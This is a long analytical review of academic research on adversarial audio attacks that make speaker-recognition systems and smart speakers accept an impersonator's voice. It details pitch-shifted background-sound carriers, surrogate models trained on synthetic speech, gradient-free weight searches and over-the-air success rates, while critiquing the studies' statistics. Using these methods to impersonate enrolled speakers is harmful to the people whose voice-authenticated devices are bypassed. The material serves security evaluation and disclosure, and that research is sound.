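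We can infer little about pitch or rhythm from these figures, because the attack changed the timbre by adding quiet instruments that played the same notes as the song. A listener who didn't know the song could easily take them for part of the arrangement, but couldn't explain a voice at the wrong pitch that way.

The study also mentions no unaltered clips among the 16. Some people will call an ordinary rock recording abnormal if a researcher asks them to look for a fault, so without unaltered clips for comparison, the results cannot show how many of the "yes" answers the attack caused. Duan and colleagues also note that a casual listener who has not been asked to look for problems would probably notice less.

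Psychologists have run a cleaner version of this experiment with pitch. Schellenberg and Trehub (2003), in *Good Pitch Memory Is Widespread*, played 48 students the theme music of television programmes such as *Friends* and *The X-Files*. Each student heard a five-second excerpt twice, once at the usual pitch and once shifted by one or two semitones, and had to pick the usual one. They were right 58% of the time when the shift was one semitone and 70% when it was two, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 48 students did the same with unfamiliar music shifted by two semitones and scored 49%.

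Schellenberg and Trehub also shifted the "correct" excerpts up and back down, so that both versions had been through the same software and students couldn't pick the right one by listening for traces of processing. The students who heard unfamiliar music could presumably tell that the two excerpts differed, but they had no way of knowing which was at the original pitch.

The risk of discovery for an attacker who shifts a song by two semitones therefore depends on how well the audience knows the recording. Colleagues may likewise notice a shift in a speaker's voice that strangers would miss, but the experiment didn't test voices. *Absolute pitch judgments of familiar melodies generalize across timbre and octave* (2023) reports that most listeners can detect a shift of a single semitone in a familiar recording, though they may be relying on the sound of the instruments as well as the pitch.

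### Ratings for altered speech

Duan and colleagues applied the method to speech in 2023. They took 30 recordings of 5 to 15 seconds and made 90 altered samples: 30 with noise, 30 with background sounds and 30 with the pitch and rhythm changes described in the previous section. Thirty student volunteers compared each sample with its original and rated the similarity from 1 to 7. Unlike with qDev, a higher score is better for the attacker.

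Following the 2022 procedure, the researchers trained a random forest on the speech samples and called its output the speech-regression score (SRS). They compared it with both norms, the signal-to-carrier ratio and two measures from speech research. The first, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, measures how much of a voice's energy lies in its harmonics, and speech scientists use it to assess hoarseness. The second, NISQA, is a neural network that predicts speech quality without access to the original. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each measure with the listeners' ratings, which is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. A useful norm would have a strongly negative correlation, since a bigger change should mean less similarity.

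| Measure | Noise | Background sounds | Pitch and rhythm changes | All 90 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRS | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| NISQA | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| L2 norm | −0.77 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| L∞ norm | −0.67 | −0.54 | 0.07 | −0.41 |

Several of the ordinary measures work for noise. The L2 norm even has a stronger rank correlation than SRS, at −0.93 against 0.79. For pitch and rhythm changes, every measure except SRS falls below 0.4.

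The SRS figures are hard to interpret because Duan and colleagues trained it on their own speech samples and don't mention setting any aside for the test. If the 0.92 comes from clips used in training, it mostly shows that a forest can reproduce 30 ratings. In the music study, the error more than doubled on new clips, which gives some idea of how much SRS's performance would likely drop. NISQA had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the study's noisy clips came from the dataset that NISQA's developers had published with it. This may help explain its 0.93 for noise.

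NISQA's low score for pitch and rhythm changes isn't necessarily a failure. NISQA predicts how good a recording sounds, while Duan and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how similar two speakers sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). A clean recording of a voice five semitones too high should get a good mark for quality and a poor one for similarity.

SRS also inherits qDev's weakness with uniform changes of speed. If re-timed speech replaces the original, the time warping realigns the two, and the forest has little difference on which to base a rating. A forest also can't extrapolate, so for speech slower than any the volunteers heard, it can only return an average of the ratings they gave to other clips.

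An attacker using SRS also has to account for its direction, since a higher score means the speech sounds more like the original. In the formula for their combined attack, Duan and colleagues add SRS to the quantity that the search minimises. As written, this would favour speech that sounds less like the original, so they presumably reversed the scale in their program.

### Why quieter copies did not score better

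When the carrier was noise, the average rating rose steadily as the noise got quieter, but this pattern didn't hold for pitch and rhythm changes. Samples with the carrier 10 to 15 decibels below the speech could score better than those with it 15 to 20 decibels below, and the correlation over the whole set was −0.10. Ratings for background sounds were similarly irregular.

The study compared samples that differed in several ways at once, rather than playing the same copy at several levels. One sample might contain a squeaky copy 25 semitones up, another a growl 25 semitones down, and a third speech at twice or half its normal rate. A low growl can have plenty of energy and still be hard to hear, because human ears are insensitive to very low frequencies, while a squeak with far less energy stands out. For re-timed speech, as the previous section explained, it isn't clear what the ratio measured.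 The results therefore don't show that turning a given copy down makes it more objectionable. That would be surprising, since at some point the copy becomes inaudible and only the original clip is left.

There are also only thirty samples, which leaves a handful in each loudness band, so one unpleasant sample can pull down a band's average. If each sample counts once, a measured correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.44 to 0.27. The data rule out a strong link between loudness and rating across this mixture of sounds, but not a moderate one.

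Evaluators have reason to distrust a decibel figure alone for these carriers, because two attacks with the same signal-to-carrier ratio may sound very different. A limit on the ratio doesn't guarantee that listeners will find the result acceptable.

### Forty-five new listeners

Duan and colleagues then tested the finished attack, which mixes pitch-shifted background sounds into the speech. They asked 45 students who had not taken part before to rate clips from this attack, from SMACK and from QFA2SR, a rival attack that also works without queries. When the original speaker and the target were the same gender, the finished attack averaged 5.39 out of 7, SMACK 4.61 and QFA2SR 3.62. All three scored slightly lower when the genders differed.

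This is the best evidence for SRS, because neither the listeners nor the clips were used to train it. For the same-gender clips, SRS had predicted 4.77, 4.51 and 2.75. It ranked the three attacks correctly, and the listeners rated all of them higher than predicted, so there is no sign that the search had merely found clips that SRS scores too highly. SRS predicted the gaps between attacks less reliably. It put the combined attack a quarter of a point ahead of SMACK, while the listeners put it more than three quarters of a point ahead.

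The rating scale probably favoured the combined attack. Listeners had to judge whether two speakers sounded alike, and a brook in the background doesn't change the voice, so they could disregard the water and give a high mark. SMACK changes the melody and timing of the voice, which lowers its rating on this scale. A person who heard only the altered clips might rank them the other way round, because SMACK's intonation could sound normal while a brook would seem odd in a voice command. Yu and colleagues ran a separate study of SMACK with 168 people.

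Duan and colleagues recruited only students and other young adults for their studies, and their 2022 study included no music experts. They suggest repeating the music tests with older people and experts. Hearing at high frequencies declines with age, so older listeners might miss faint hiss that a student would catch. A sound engineer would probably recognise the metallic sound of a pitch shifter sooner than either.

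### The smallest changes people can hear

Hearing researchers measure the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a listener can reliably detect, usually by playing two sounds and asking whether they differ. *On the just noticeable difference for tempo in speech* (Quené, 2007) puts it at about 5% for speech tempo. In Stifelman's *A Study of Rate Discrimination of Time-Compressed Speech*, the threshold for artificially sped-up speech was smaller than expected and grew as the speech got faster.

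People are more sensitive to tempo when they have a regular beat to follow. *Tapping doesn't help* gives thresholds of 1% to 3% for series of tones or drumbeats, against 6% for a single isolated interval. Thresholds also vary with the test method. *Absolute Memory for Tempo in Musicians and Non-Musicians* cites 6.2% to 8.8% when listeners choose between two tempos, and 7% to 11% when they tap along and then continue alone.

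Pitch thresholds are finer still. *LaDIVA*, a paper on a computer model of voice control, cites experiments in which speakers reacted when the pitch of their own voice, as they heard it, shifted by a tenth of a semitone. These reactions were automatic corrections made while speaking, so they don't show that someone listening to a recording would notice so small a shift, but they do show how sensitive hearing is to vocal pitch.

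The 2023 experiments searched in steps of one semitone in pitch and 20% in tempo. Both steps are large compared with what listeners can detect, and the tempo step is four times Quené's threshold. Anyone comparing the altered speech with the original would notice either change, at least if the altered version replaced the original at full volume.

Listeners can notice a change without suspecting an attack. Quené points out that the same speaker's tempo typically varies by more than the threshold, so people constantly hear noticeable changes of pace without finding them odd. Pitch within a sentence is similar. In *Prominence and Expectation in Speech and Music*, listeners rated spoken phrases with pitch jumps of different sizes. They needed a jump of about four semitones to hear a word as emphasised, and about seven to hear surprise.

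These jumps are intervals between parts of a phrase, so shifting a whole recording leaves them unchanged. A sentence raised by four semitones keeps its emphasis but sounds as if someone with a higher voice had spoken it. Raising a single word by the same amount leaves the speaker's usual pitch alone but may move the stress, changing "I didn't take your *money*" to "I didn't take *your* money". A listener could accept both as natural speech, but the first change could alter their idea of who was speaking, and the second their idea of what the speaker meant.

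## Testing whether altered speech fools a model it was not built on

Changing the pitch of speech affects speaker recognisers as well as listeners, and much more strongly than changing its tempo does. In *When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2020) shifted recordings by up to 11 semitones either way and compared them with unaltered ones. The recogniser's equal error rate was 2.1% on the standard test and 38.8% on the shifted speech, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the playback rate, which alters pitch and tempo together, gave an error rate of 38.7%, so the added change of tempo apparently made no difference. They didn't test tempo alone because they considered its effect on speaker verification small.

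### What the model takes from each frame

A pitch shift changes every voiced frame of the spectrogram. If the shift is done by stretching and resampling, the formants move too. In a recogniser with 80 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, raising the pitch by two semitones this way moves a formant at 500 Hz up by one or two bands and one at 2,500 Hz up by about three. The gaps between formants also grow, and *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (2026) uses the average gap as an index of vocal tract length.

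Slowing a recording at constant pitch mostly repeats existing frames, which still reflect the same vocal tract and vocal folds.

In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict measurable features of a voice from its speaker embedding, using seven embedding models. They could recover average pitch and several measures of voice quality, but they predicted speech rate, the length of voiced segments and the variation in pitch poorly. Shifting the pitch of the whole voice therefore changes a feature that the embeddings capture, while changing the rhythm or intonation mostly affects features they capture poorly.

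Embeddings also contain information unrelated to the speaker. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments that recovered words, channel conditions and utterance length from one widely used type of embedding. Carbonneau and colleagues added white noise to recordings and measured how well each model could distinguish them from clean recordings of the same person. With the noise 20 decibels below the speech, error rates were between 15% and 38%, where 50% would mean the model couldn't tell the recordings apart.

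A quiet carrier can matter partly because recognisers usually take the logarithm of the energy in each band, so a change in a quiet band counts as much as one in a loud band. Suppose the speech in some band is 30 decibels below its usual level, and the carrier there is 15 decibels below that level. The carrier raises the band by about 15 decibels but barely changes the clip's total energy.

### How much timing matters

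In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) cut recordings into three pieces, shuffled them and compared the embedding of each shuffled recording with that of the original. The cosine similarity was 0.98 or 0.99 for two speaker models and 0.84 for a third. They then left the phonemes (individual speech sounds) in order but shuffled three pieces inside each one. People could no longer understand the speech, yet the similarities were still between 0.73 and 0.79. Speech recognisers also still worked on this speech, but less consistently. The word error rate rose from 2% to 20% for one model and from 3% to 47% for another.

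Deng and colleagues conclude that audio models rely mainly on local temporal features, meaning patterns shorter than a phoneme. Pitch is local in this sense, whereas the pace of a sentence is spread over many phonemes. A 120 Hz voice completes more than three cycles in 30 milliseconds, so even a third of a vowel can be enough to show its pitch.

Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, shuffled the frames within each training and test segment. On clean studio speech, one network's equal error rate fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. On VoxCeleb, a harder collection of speech recorded in everyday conditions, their best network did need the frame order, and its error rate rose from 2.4% to 6.6%.

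An attacker can scramble only the test speech, because the model is already trained. When Neururer and colleagues did that to the same network, its error rate reached 23.5%. A network that can manage without timing can therefore still fail when timing changes after training. But scrambling frames distorts speech far more than speaking 20% faster does, so the result doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues. Carbonneau and colleagues found that all seven models could partly separate a person's short utterances from their long ones, so changing a clip's tempo might also move its embedding just by changing its length.

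### Away from one voice, towards another

Most of this evidence concerns altering a voice so that the recogniser no longer matches it to its speaker. That is enough for someone who wants to hide, but an impersonator has to make the recogniser return one particular name. Raising the pitch of a man's voice may bring it closer to several women's voices, and the attacker has little control over which is nearest.

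Noise designed only to fool a speech transcriber can also stop a speaker recogniser from matching a voice to its owner. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, added noise that made DeepSpeech transcribe chosen phrases, then gave the clips to two speaker recognisers. At a threshold that let through 0.1% of impostors, both recognisers accepted every speaker when the phrase was "yes". For a very long sentence, one recogniser accepted only 44% of speakers and the other 72%. The noise didn't make the voices match any other particular speaker.

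Large pitch shifts can also stop people from recognising the speaker, in which case the recogniser's mistake is hardly adversarial. Zheng and colleagues asked people to judge 30 pairs of recordings, and the listeners were wrong half the time with pitch-shifted speech, no better than guessing.

### Building a surrogate from synthetic speech

In a 2023 study, Duan and colleagues tested whether altered speech could pass for a chosen person's on models the attacker had never queried. The attacker needs a surrogate model that recognises the target, but is assumed to have only eight seconds of the target's speech, so the researchers supplemented it with synthetic speech in the target's voice.

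Synthetic speech can work here because the surrogate doesn't need a complete model of the person's voice. Eight seconds of speech are enough to roughly estimate the voice's pitch and timbre, which are the main things embeddings record. But they contain few different words, so a network trained on them alone might learn to recognise the sentence instead of the speaker. Synthetic clips add other sentences in a similar voice, so the network can learn what stays the same. Errors in the synthetic rhythm probably matter little, since recognisers make little use of rhythm.

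Duan and colleagues tested 12 such models on real recordings of the people they were meant to recognise. The weakest model identified 82% of the target's clips, and 86% of the clips it attributed to the target were the target's. Two models trained on real speech scored 97% to 98% on both measures.

The check may make the synthetic models look better than they are, because the target's clips came from one speech collection and everyone else's from another. Embeddings retain traces of recording conditions, so some of the apparent voice recognition could have come from differences between the collections. Using a single collection for all the speakers would have ruled this out.

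The researchers built four target models for the transfer experiment and trained each on real speech from the same three men and three women. Two were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the input, and two were time-delay networks, which combine frames from several points in time. Their accuracy on ordinary speech was between 96.5% and 100%.

The surrogates used four different network designs, again two of each type. Duan and colleagues trained one surrogate per design for each of the six people, 24 in all. Each was trained to recognise its target from synthetic speech, alongside three to eight other speakers who did not appear in the target models. The team made 20 adversarial examples on each surrogate with each kind of carrier, or 480 per kind. They then repeated everything with surrogates trained on the target's real speech.

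### A search without a gradient

For noise, the attacker can follow the surrogate's gradient. For altered speech and background sounds, Duan and colleagues measured distortion with their speech-regression score (SRS), which predicts listeners' ratings but has no useful gradient. If one of the decision trees behind SRS splits clips at a loudness deviation of 2,000, moving from 1,940 to 1,950 changes nothing, while crossing 2,000 makes the prediction jump. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to adjust the audio.

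A grid search doesn't need a gradient, because it only compares the attack loss and perception score of each setting. For pitch and rhythm, there are at most the 510 combinations worked out earlier. For background sounds, Duan and colleagues searched for the best weights on 30 recordings, in steps of 0.005 up to a threshold of 0.05. If the threshold applies to the sum of the weights, there are about 848 million possible mixtures. If they used only one recording at a time, there would be 300 settings to test. They don't say how many they tried.

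A small grid of pitches and rates limits the attacker, but it may help the attack transfer to other models. A noise attack has enough freedom to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that no other model shares. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a standard noise attack reduced the similarity between the altered and original voice to 0.05 on the surrogate, but only to 0.65 and 0.67 on two unseen models. Computing the noise partly on shuffled speech, so that it depended less on one exact sequence, lowered the similarity on the unseen models to 0.59 and 0.61. An attacker who can choose only a pitch and a rate has far less opportunity to overfit to the surrogate. Nobody has tested whether this is why feature-twisted carriers transfer better than noise.

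### How often the examples transferred

The match rate is the share of examples to which the surrogate and target models assign the same wrong label. Here the two models had only one speaker in common, the person the attacker wanted to imitate, so every match was an impersonation that worked on both models.

The table gives the average over the four target models for surrogates trained on synthetic speech, with the figure for real speech in brackets.

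| Surrogate | Noise | Feature-twisted | Environmental sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, first design | 0.14 (0.16) | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.24 (0.29) |
| Convolutional, second design | 0.11 (0.15) | 0.15 (0.17) | 0.23 (0.26) |
| Time-delay, first design | 0.13 (0.15) | 0.17 (0.18) | 0.27 (0.31) |
| Time-delay, second design | 0.14 (0.16) | 0.22 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.31) |
| Average | 0.13 (0.15) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.25 (0.29) |

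Synthetic speech worked less well than real speech in all twelve comparisons, but its average success rates were only 12% to 16% lower. Even with real speech, at least two-thirds of the examples failed in every row. Better synthetic voices would therefore not have solved the attacker's main problem, which is that the surrogate and the target are different networks.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a similar result for speech recognition. Even a surrogate trained on the target's own data produced weaker attacks than direct access to the target, with word error rates 8 to 9 percentage points lower.

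The type of network also mattered in the speaker experiment. When the surrogate and target were both convolutional or both time-delay networks, feature-twisted examples matched about 20% of the time, compared with 16% when the types differed. For environmental sounds, the figures were 28% and 22%.

The carriers were not tested under equivalent limits. Duan and colleagues used 0.05 as the limit for both noise and environmental sounds, but it applied to the largest change in any sample for noise and to the mixing weight for environmental sounds. They give no comparable limit for feature-twisted speech. Environmental sounds may have transferred better because of the sounds themselves, because they were louder, or because the search was larger. The researchers also report pitch and rhythm together, so the 0.18 can't be attributed to either one alone, although the other experiments suggest that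 pitch was probably responsible.

### Reading a match rate of 0.18

Fewer than one in five feature-twisted examples fooled a given unseen model. The true effect could be even smaller, because the target models were closed-set systems that label every clip as one of six people. If an attacker tried to pass off a stranger's unaltered clip as each of the six in turn, the model would give it the same label each time, so one attempt in six (0.17) would succeed without any manipulation.

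Duan and colleagues don't say whose speech they altered in this test. If it came from strangers, the feature-twisted result is about what chance would give, provided the surrogates also returned the target's name, and the noise result is below chance. If it came from the other enrolled speakers, the rate without an attack would be close to zero, since the models were at least 96.5% accurate. They also report no match rate for unaltered clips, which would have shown how much the pitch and rhythm changes achieved.

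It's also unclear whether all 480 examples fooled the surrogates they were made on. If only half the feature-twisted ones did, a match rate of 0.18 would mean that 36% of the successful ones transferred. Transfer would then be fairly good, and the weakness would be the small grid, which often contains no setting that turns one voice into another.

A low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over many, could hide a weakness that another surrogate would expose. The rates for individual pairs of surrogate design and target, all with synthetic speech, ranged from 0.04 for one pairing with noise to 0.34 for one with environmental sounds. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale with image detectors, testing 3,540 source-target pairs per attack. Evaluators should therefore try several surrogates and report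 the worst result as well as the mean.

### The transferability-perception ratio

An attack that transfers well may also sound terrible. Duan and colleagues combined the two considerations in a transferability-perception ratio:

ratio = m / (8 − SRS)

where m is the match rate. The denominator is 1 for a perfect SRS of 7, and 7 for the worst possible SRS of 1. With a match rate of 0.18 and an SRS of 5, the ratio is 0.18 / 3, or 0.06. At an SRS of 6 it would be 0.09.

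The formula gives some very different attacks the same ratio. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time and sounds perfect has a ratio of 0.1, and so does one that succeeds 70% of the time with the worst possible score. The ratio also rises unevenly as the SRS improves, doubling when the SRS goes from 6 to 7 but increasing by only a sixth when it goes from 1 to 2.

The published ratios have a more basic problem. For environmental sounds, Duan and colleagues report ratios of 0.14 when the attacker knows four seconds of the target's speech, 0.25 for eight seconds and 0.259 for twelve. The match rates in the table, which are for eight seconds, also average 0.25 for environmental sounds. The ratio can equal the match rate only if the denominator is 1, which requires an SRS of 7.

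An average SRS of 7 is hardly possible, because SRS averages the volunteers' ratings and every volunteer would have to rate every included clip 7. In later tests of the finished attack, which also uses environmental sounds, the average SRS for each model or device was between 3.4 and 5.2. Those tests allowed a somewhat higher total weight, 0.08, so the earlier examples may have scored better.

With a match rate of 0.25 and scores in that range, the ratio should be between about 0.05 and 0.09. A ratio of 0.25 at an SRS of 5.2 would need a match rate of 0.70, more than twice the highest rate for any pairing with synthetic speech. At an SRS of 3.4, it would need a match rate of 1.15, which is impossible.

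Computing the ratio for each example and then averaging doesn't explain the discrepancy. A matched example contributes 1 / (8 − SRS), which is never more than 1, and an unmatched one contributes nothing, so the average still can't exceed the match rate. The researchers may have rescaled SRS before using it, or plotted the match rate by mistake, but the paper mentions neither. The ratio doesn't appear in the slides from Duan and colleagues' 2024 conference talk. Because the discrepancy is unexplained, the published ratios shouldn't be used as measurements of transfer per point of lost quality.

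Of the carriers, environmental sounds had the highest match rates, and the volunteers in the first speech study also rated them better overall than noise or feature-twisted speech.

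## Pitch-shifted background sounds, in files and over the air

Duan and colleagues built their final attack from background sounds because these had transferred better than noise or altered speech, and listeners had disliked them less. They tried to strengthen the attack in three ways: shifting the pitch of the background sound, changing its rhythm, and running an ordinary noise attack on top of the mixture.

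They compared the results using the transferability-perception ratio, which rises with both the match rate and the predicted similarity score, SRS. For the sound of hail, the ratio was 0.26 with a pitch shift, 0.18 with a change of rhythm and 0.05 with added noise. They report that pitch shifting did best throughout the comparison.

This fits the evidence that speaker recognisers depend more on the spectrum than on timing. The sound of hail has energy across a wide range of frequencies, and a pitch shift moves that energy into different mel bands, so an attacker can try to place it where the original voice and the target's voice differ. Slowing the hail down without changing its pitch spreads out the impacts but leaves their spectrum much the same. Duan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

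The choice of sound also made a large difference. A brook reached a ratio of 0.29, a rooster 0.26 and an alarm 0.25, while a clip labelled Rock2 reached only 0.16. Music was generally a poor carrier, even after the researchers altered it.

The comparison does not include hail at its original pitch. The nearest substitute is the earlier experiment, in which unshifted background sounds reached a ratio of 0.25 with the same eight seconds of the target's speech. Pitch-shifted hail barely improves on that. The published ratios are also too high to fit the formula, as the previous section explained, so they give at best a rough ranking.

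### Choosing the sounds and their weights

The attacker first tests 200 background recordings on a surrogate model and keeps the 50 with the best ratios, then shifts each by up to 25 semitones up or down to find its best pitch. The attacker therefore discards sounds that work badly at their original pitch without testing them at other pitches.

Duan and colleagues don't say how the attacker calculates the ratio at this point. A match rate compares a surrogate with a target, and the attacker has no access to the target. The attacker could use another surrogate in its place or count successes on one model.

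The attacker next decides how much of each sound to add. This stage uses six surrogates, three convolutional and three time-delay networks. All six learn the target's voice from the same synthetic speech, but each learns it alongside a different set of 6 to 16 other speakers. The search looks for the weights γ₁ to γ₅₀ that minimise

(1/6) Σₙ Jₙ(x + Σₖ γₖδₖ, y) + c · SRS(x, x + Σₖ γₖδₖ)

while keeping Σₖ γₖ ≤ 0.08

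Here x is the original speech, δₖ is the k-th pitch-shifted sound, y is the target speaker's label and Jₙ is the loss on the n-th surrogate. The researchers scale each loss to between 0 and 1 so that no single surrogate dominates the average. A mixture that relies on a peculiarity of one network improves the average only slightly unless it also works on the other five.

The last term has the wrong sign, since a higher SRS is better. Suppose two mixtures both have an average loss of 0.3, but one has an SRS of 5 and the other an SRS of 3. With c = 0.1, the printed objective is 0.8 for the better mixture and 0.6 for the worse one, so the search picks the worse one.

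A consistent version would be

(1/6) Σₙ Jₙ(x + Σₖ γₖδₖ, y) + c · [8 − SRS(x, x + Σₖ γₖδₖ)]

which gives 0.6 for the better clip and 0.8 for the worse. Duan and colleagues already use 8 − SRS as the denominator of their ratio, so this is probably what they intended. Subtracting c · SRS would select the same weights, because the 8 only adds a constant. They give no value for c, although it determines how much success the search will sacrifice for better sound.

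The limit of 0.08 doesn't determine the loudness of the background either. If every sound starts with the same energy as the speech, a single sound at the limit is about 22 decibels below the speech. Fifty unrelated sounds at 0.0016 each also add up to 0.08, but together they are about 39 decibels below the speech, because their amplitudes partly cancel and only their energies add. The researchers don't report the signal-to-carrier ratios of the finished clips.

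### Searching fifty weights at once

Fifty weights are far too many for a grid search, and SRS has no useful gradient to follow. Duan and colleagues therefore used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method that estimates a slope by trial. It nudges all the weights at once, each up or down at random, and computes the objective. It then nudges them all the opposite way and computes the objective again. The estimated slope for weight k is

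[L(γ + hs) − L(γ − hs)] / (2h · sₖ)

where L is the objective, h is the size of the nudge, and sₖ is 1 if weight k first went up and −1 if it went down.

Any single estimate is poor because it mixes the effects of all 50 weights, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Each step needs two evaluations, instead of the 100 needed to nudge the weights one at a time.

The search usually converged after about 500 steps, sometimes on a mediocre solution. The researchers therefore restarted it from 50 random sets of weights and kept the best result, so one clip could take up to 25,000 steps. The search runs entirely on the attacker's own models, so the target's operator doesn't see the failed attempts.

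### Success on audio files

In 2023 tests, Duan and colleagues first fed the clips to four recognisers as audio files. Two were neural networks, DeepSpeaker and ECAPA-TDNN, and two were older statistical models. The targets were three men and three women, each with about 15 seconds of enrolment speech. The average success rate was 60.2% when the original speaker and the target had the same gender and 54.6% when they did not.

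The individual results average slightly higher, at 62.6% for same-gender trials and 55.1% for different-gender trials. The researchers made 240 clips for each recogniser, and the percentages are consistent with 120 clips per gender condition. That would mean 901 successes in 1,440 same-gender trials and 794 in 1,440 different-gender trials, though the researchers may have used the same clips for more than one task.

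| Task | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | 78.3% | 69.8% |
| Open-set identification | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| Verification | 54.2% | 48.1% |

The averages combine three tasks, but the figure for closed-set identification, which has no threshold, is more than 20 points higher than the figures for the other two. The lower figures are the relevant ones for testing a system that can reject a voice.

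The thresholds in this experiment were also fairly lenient. In verification, the four recognisers accepted between 5% and 12% of unaltered recordings from people who were not enrolled. ECAPA-TDNN accepted 4.9%, and the attack raised this to 56.7% for same-gender pairs. It rejected only 0.4% of genuine speech, so its operator could have raised the threshold without inconveniencing many users, and the attack would presumably have succeeded less often.

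The other attacks did worse. For same-gender pairs, QFA2SR succeeded 40.0% of the time, SMACK 29.9%, Occam 19.2% and FakeBob 11.3%. Occam and FakeBob normally need thousands of queries to the target, and Duan and colleagues don't say how many they allowed. The low scores may therefore show little about how these two attacks perform with the access they were designed for.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more of the target's speech, up to a point. In same-gender open-set tests, the success rate rose from 21.3% with two seconds of speech to 55.2% with eight, and only slightly more with sixteen. Among samples of equal length, those with more distinct phonemes gave better results, by up to ten percentage points.

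### Through a loudspeaker

Attacks are harder to carry out when a clip is played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound. A perturbation usually has to be stronger to survive these changes. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically hear over-the-air attacks on speech recognisers. A background sound doesn't have to be inaudible, so it seems well suited to playback over the air.

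Duan and colleagues tested an Amazon Echo Plus, a Google Home Mini and an Apple HomePod by playing the clips from a small portable loudspeaker half a metre away. For each task, they played 12 clips in which the original speaker and the target were of the same gender and 12 in which they were of different genders.

| Device and task | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo, open-set identification | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
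| Amazon Echo, verification | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Google Home, verification | 5 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Apple HomePod, verification | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Total | 28 of 48 (58.3%) | 23 of 48 (47.9%) |

With 48 attempts each, the measured rate of 58.3% is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 71%, and the 47.9% with about 34% to 62%. The gap between the genders could easily be due to chance, although the much larger tests on audio files found a gap in the same direction.

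The enrolled voices came from Google's text-to-speech service, not from real people. Synthetic voices probably vary less from sentence to sentence than human ones, which might make them easier or harder to imitate. The researchers also don't report a control in which they played the original clips without background sound, so it's hard to tell how strict each device was. The HomePod accepted three of FakeBob's 24 clips, while the other devices accepted none, so its threshold may have been looser.

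Across both gender conditions, the new attack succeeded 51 times out of 96, compared with 26 for QFA2SR, 14 for SMACK, 10 for Occam and 3 for FakeBob. In their conference slides, Duan and colleagues call the lead over SMACK a 264% improvement, which is correct but sounds more precise than 51 successes against 14.

QFA2SR did much better in its developers' tests than in Duan and colleagues' tests. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 60% against Google Assistant and 46% against Siri. When Duan and colleagues ran the attack, it succeeded in 5 of 24 attempts on the Google Home and 9 of 24 on the HomePod. The attack assumes that the attacker has speech from everyone enrolled on the device, and Duan and colleagues don't say whether they supplied it. Differences in rooms, loudspeakers and enrolled voices could also account for some of the gap.

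### Farther from the device

Duan and colleagues repeated the device tests at five distances. Each entry in the table is a total over 48 attempts across the same four combinations of device and task.

| Distance | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 29 (60.4%) | 23 (47.9%) |
| 0.5 m | 28 (58.3%) | 23 (47.9%) |
| 1 m | 25 (52.1%) | 18 (37.5%) |
| 2 m | 17 (35.4%) | 13 (27.1%) |
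| 4 m | 10 (20.8%) | 7 (14.6%) |

The researchers attribute the fall to the energy the sound loses on its way to the device. In open space, sound weakens by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, or by 24 decibels between 0.25 and 4 metres. Speech and carrier weaken by the same amount, but the carrier starts out much quieter, so the room's noise and echoes mask it first. A device four metres away may receive usable speech and very little of the brook.

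Some of the fall may be unrelated to the attack, because recognisers also have more trouble with genuine speakers who are far away. The researchers don't report how often the devices recognised the enrolled speakers themselves at four metres. The attack remained most successful against the HomePod, with nine successes in 12 same-gender attempts at one metre and four at four metres.

Duan and colleagues reported their findings to all three manufacturers, which thanked them. Google confirmed a "voice mismatch issue" but closed the case, saying that the attack requires someone to add a malicious node. The researchers don't explain "malicious node", but it presumably means the loudspeaker, which an attacker would have to place near the device or take over. When the paper came out, the researchers were still in contact with Amazon and Apple. The success rates apply to the software the devices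 ran at that time, which the manufacturers may have changed since.

### The part played by pitch

Duan and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time and repeating the device test at half a metre, with 96 attempts per version.

| Version of the attack | Successes |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51 (53.1%) |
| Pitch-shifted copies of the speech instead of background sounds | 32 (33.3%) |
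| Noise instead of background sounds | 28 (29.2%) |
| No synthetic speech for training the surrogates | 30 (31.3%) |
| Six surrogates of one type, convolutional | 42 (43.8%) |
| Six surrogates of one type, time-delay | 44 (45.8%) |

With a single surrogate, the attack succeeded in about 30 of 96 attempts, whichever type of network the researchers used.

The full method is probably more effective than pitch-shifted speech. It led by 20 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true difference of roughly 6 to 34 points. If the two were equally effective, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

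Pitch-shifted speech succeeded four more times than noise, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a 9-point advantage for noise to a 17-point advantage for pitch-shifted speech. If the two carriers were equally effective, chance would produce a gap of at least four successes more than half the time. The test therefore doesn't show that shifting the pitch of speech works better than adding noise. Reliably detecting a true difference of 4 points would require around 1,900 clips per carrier.

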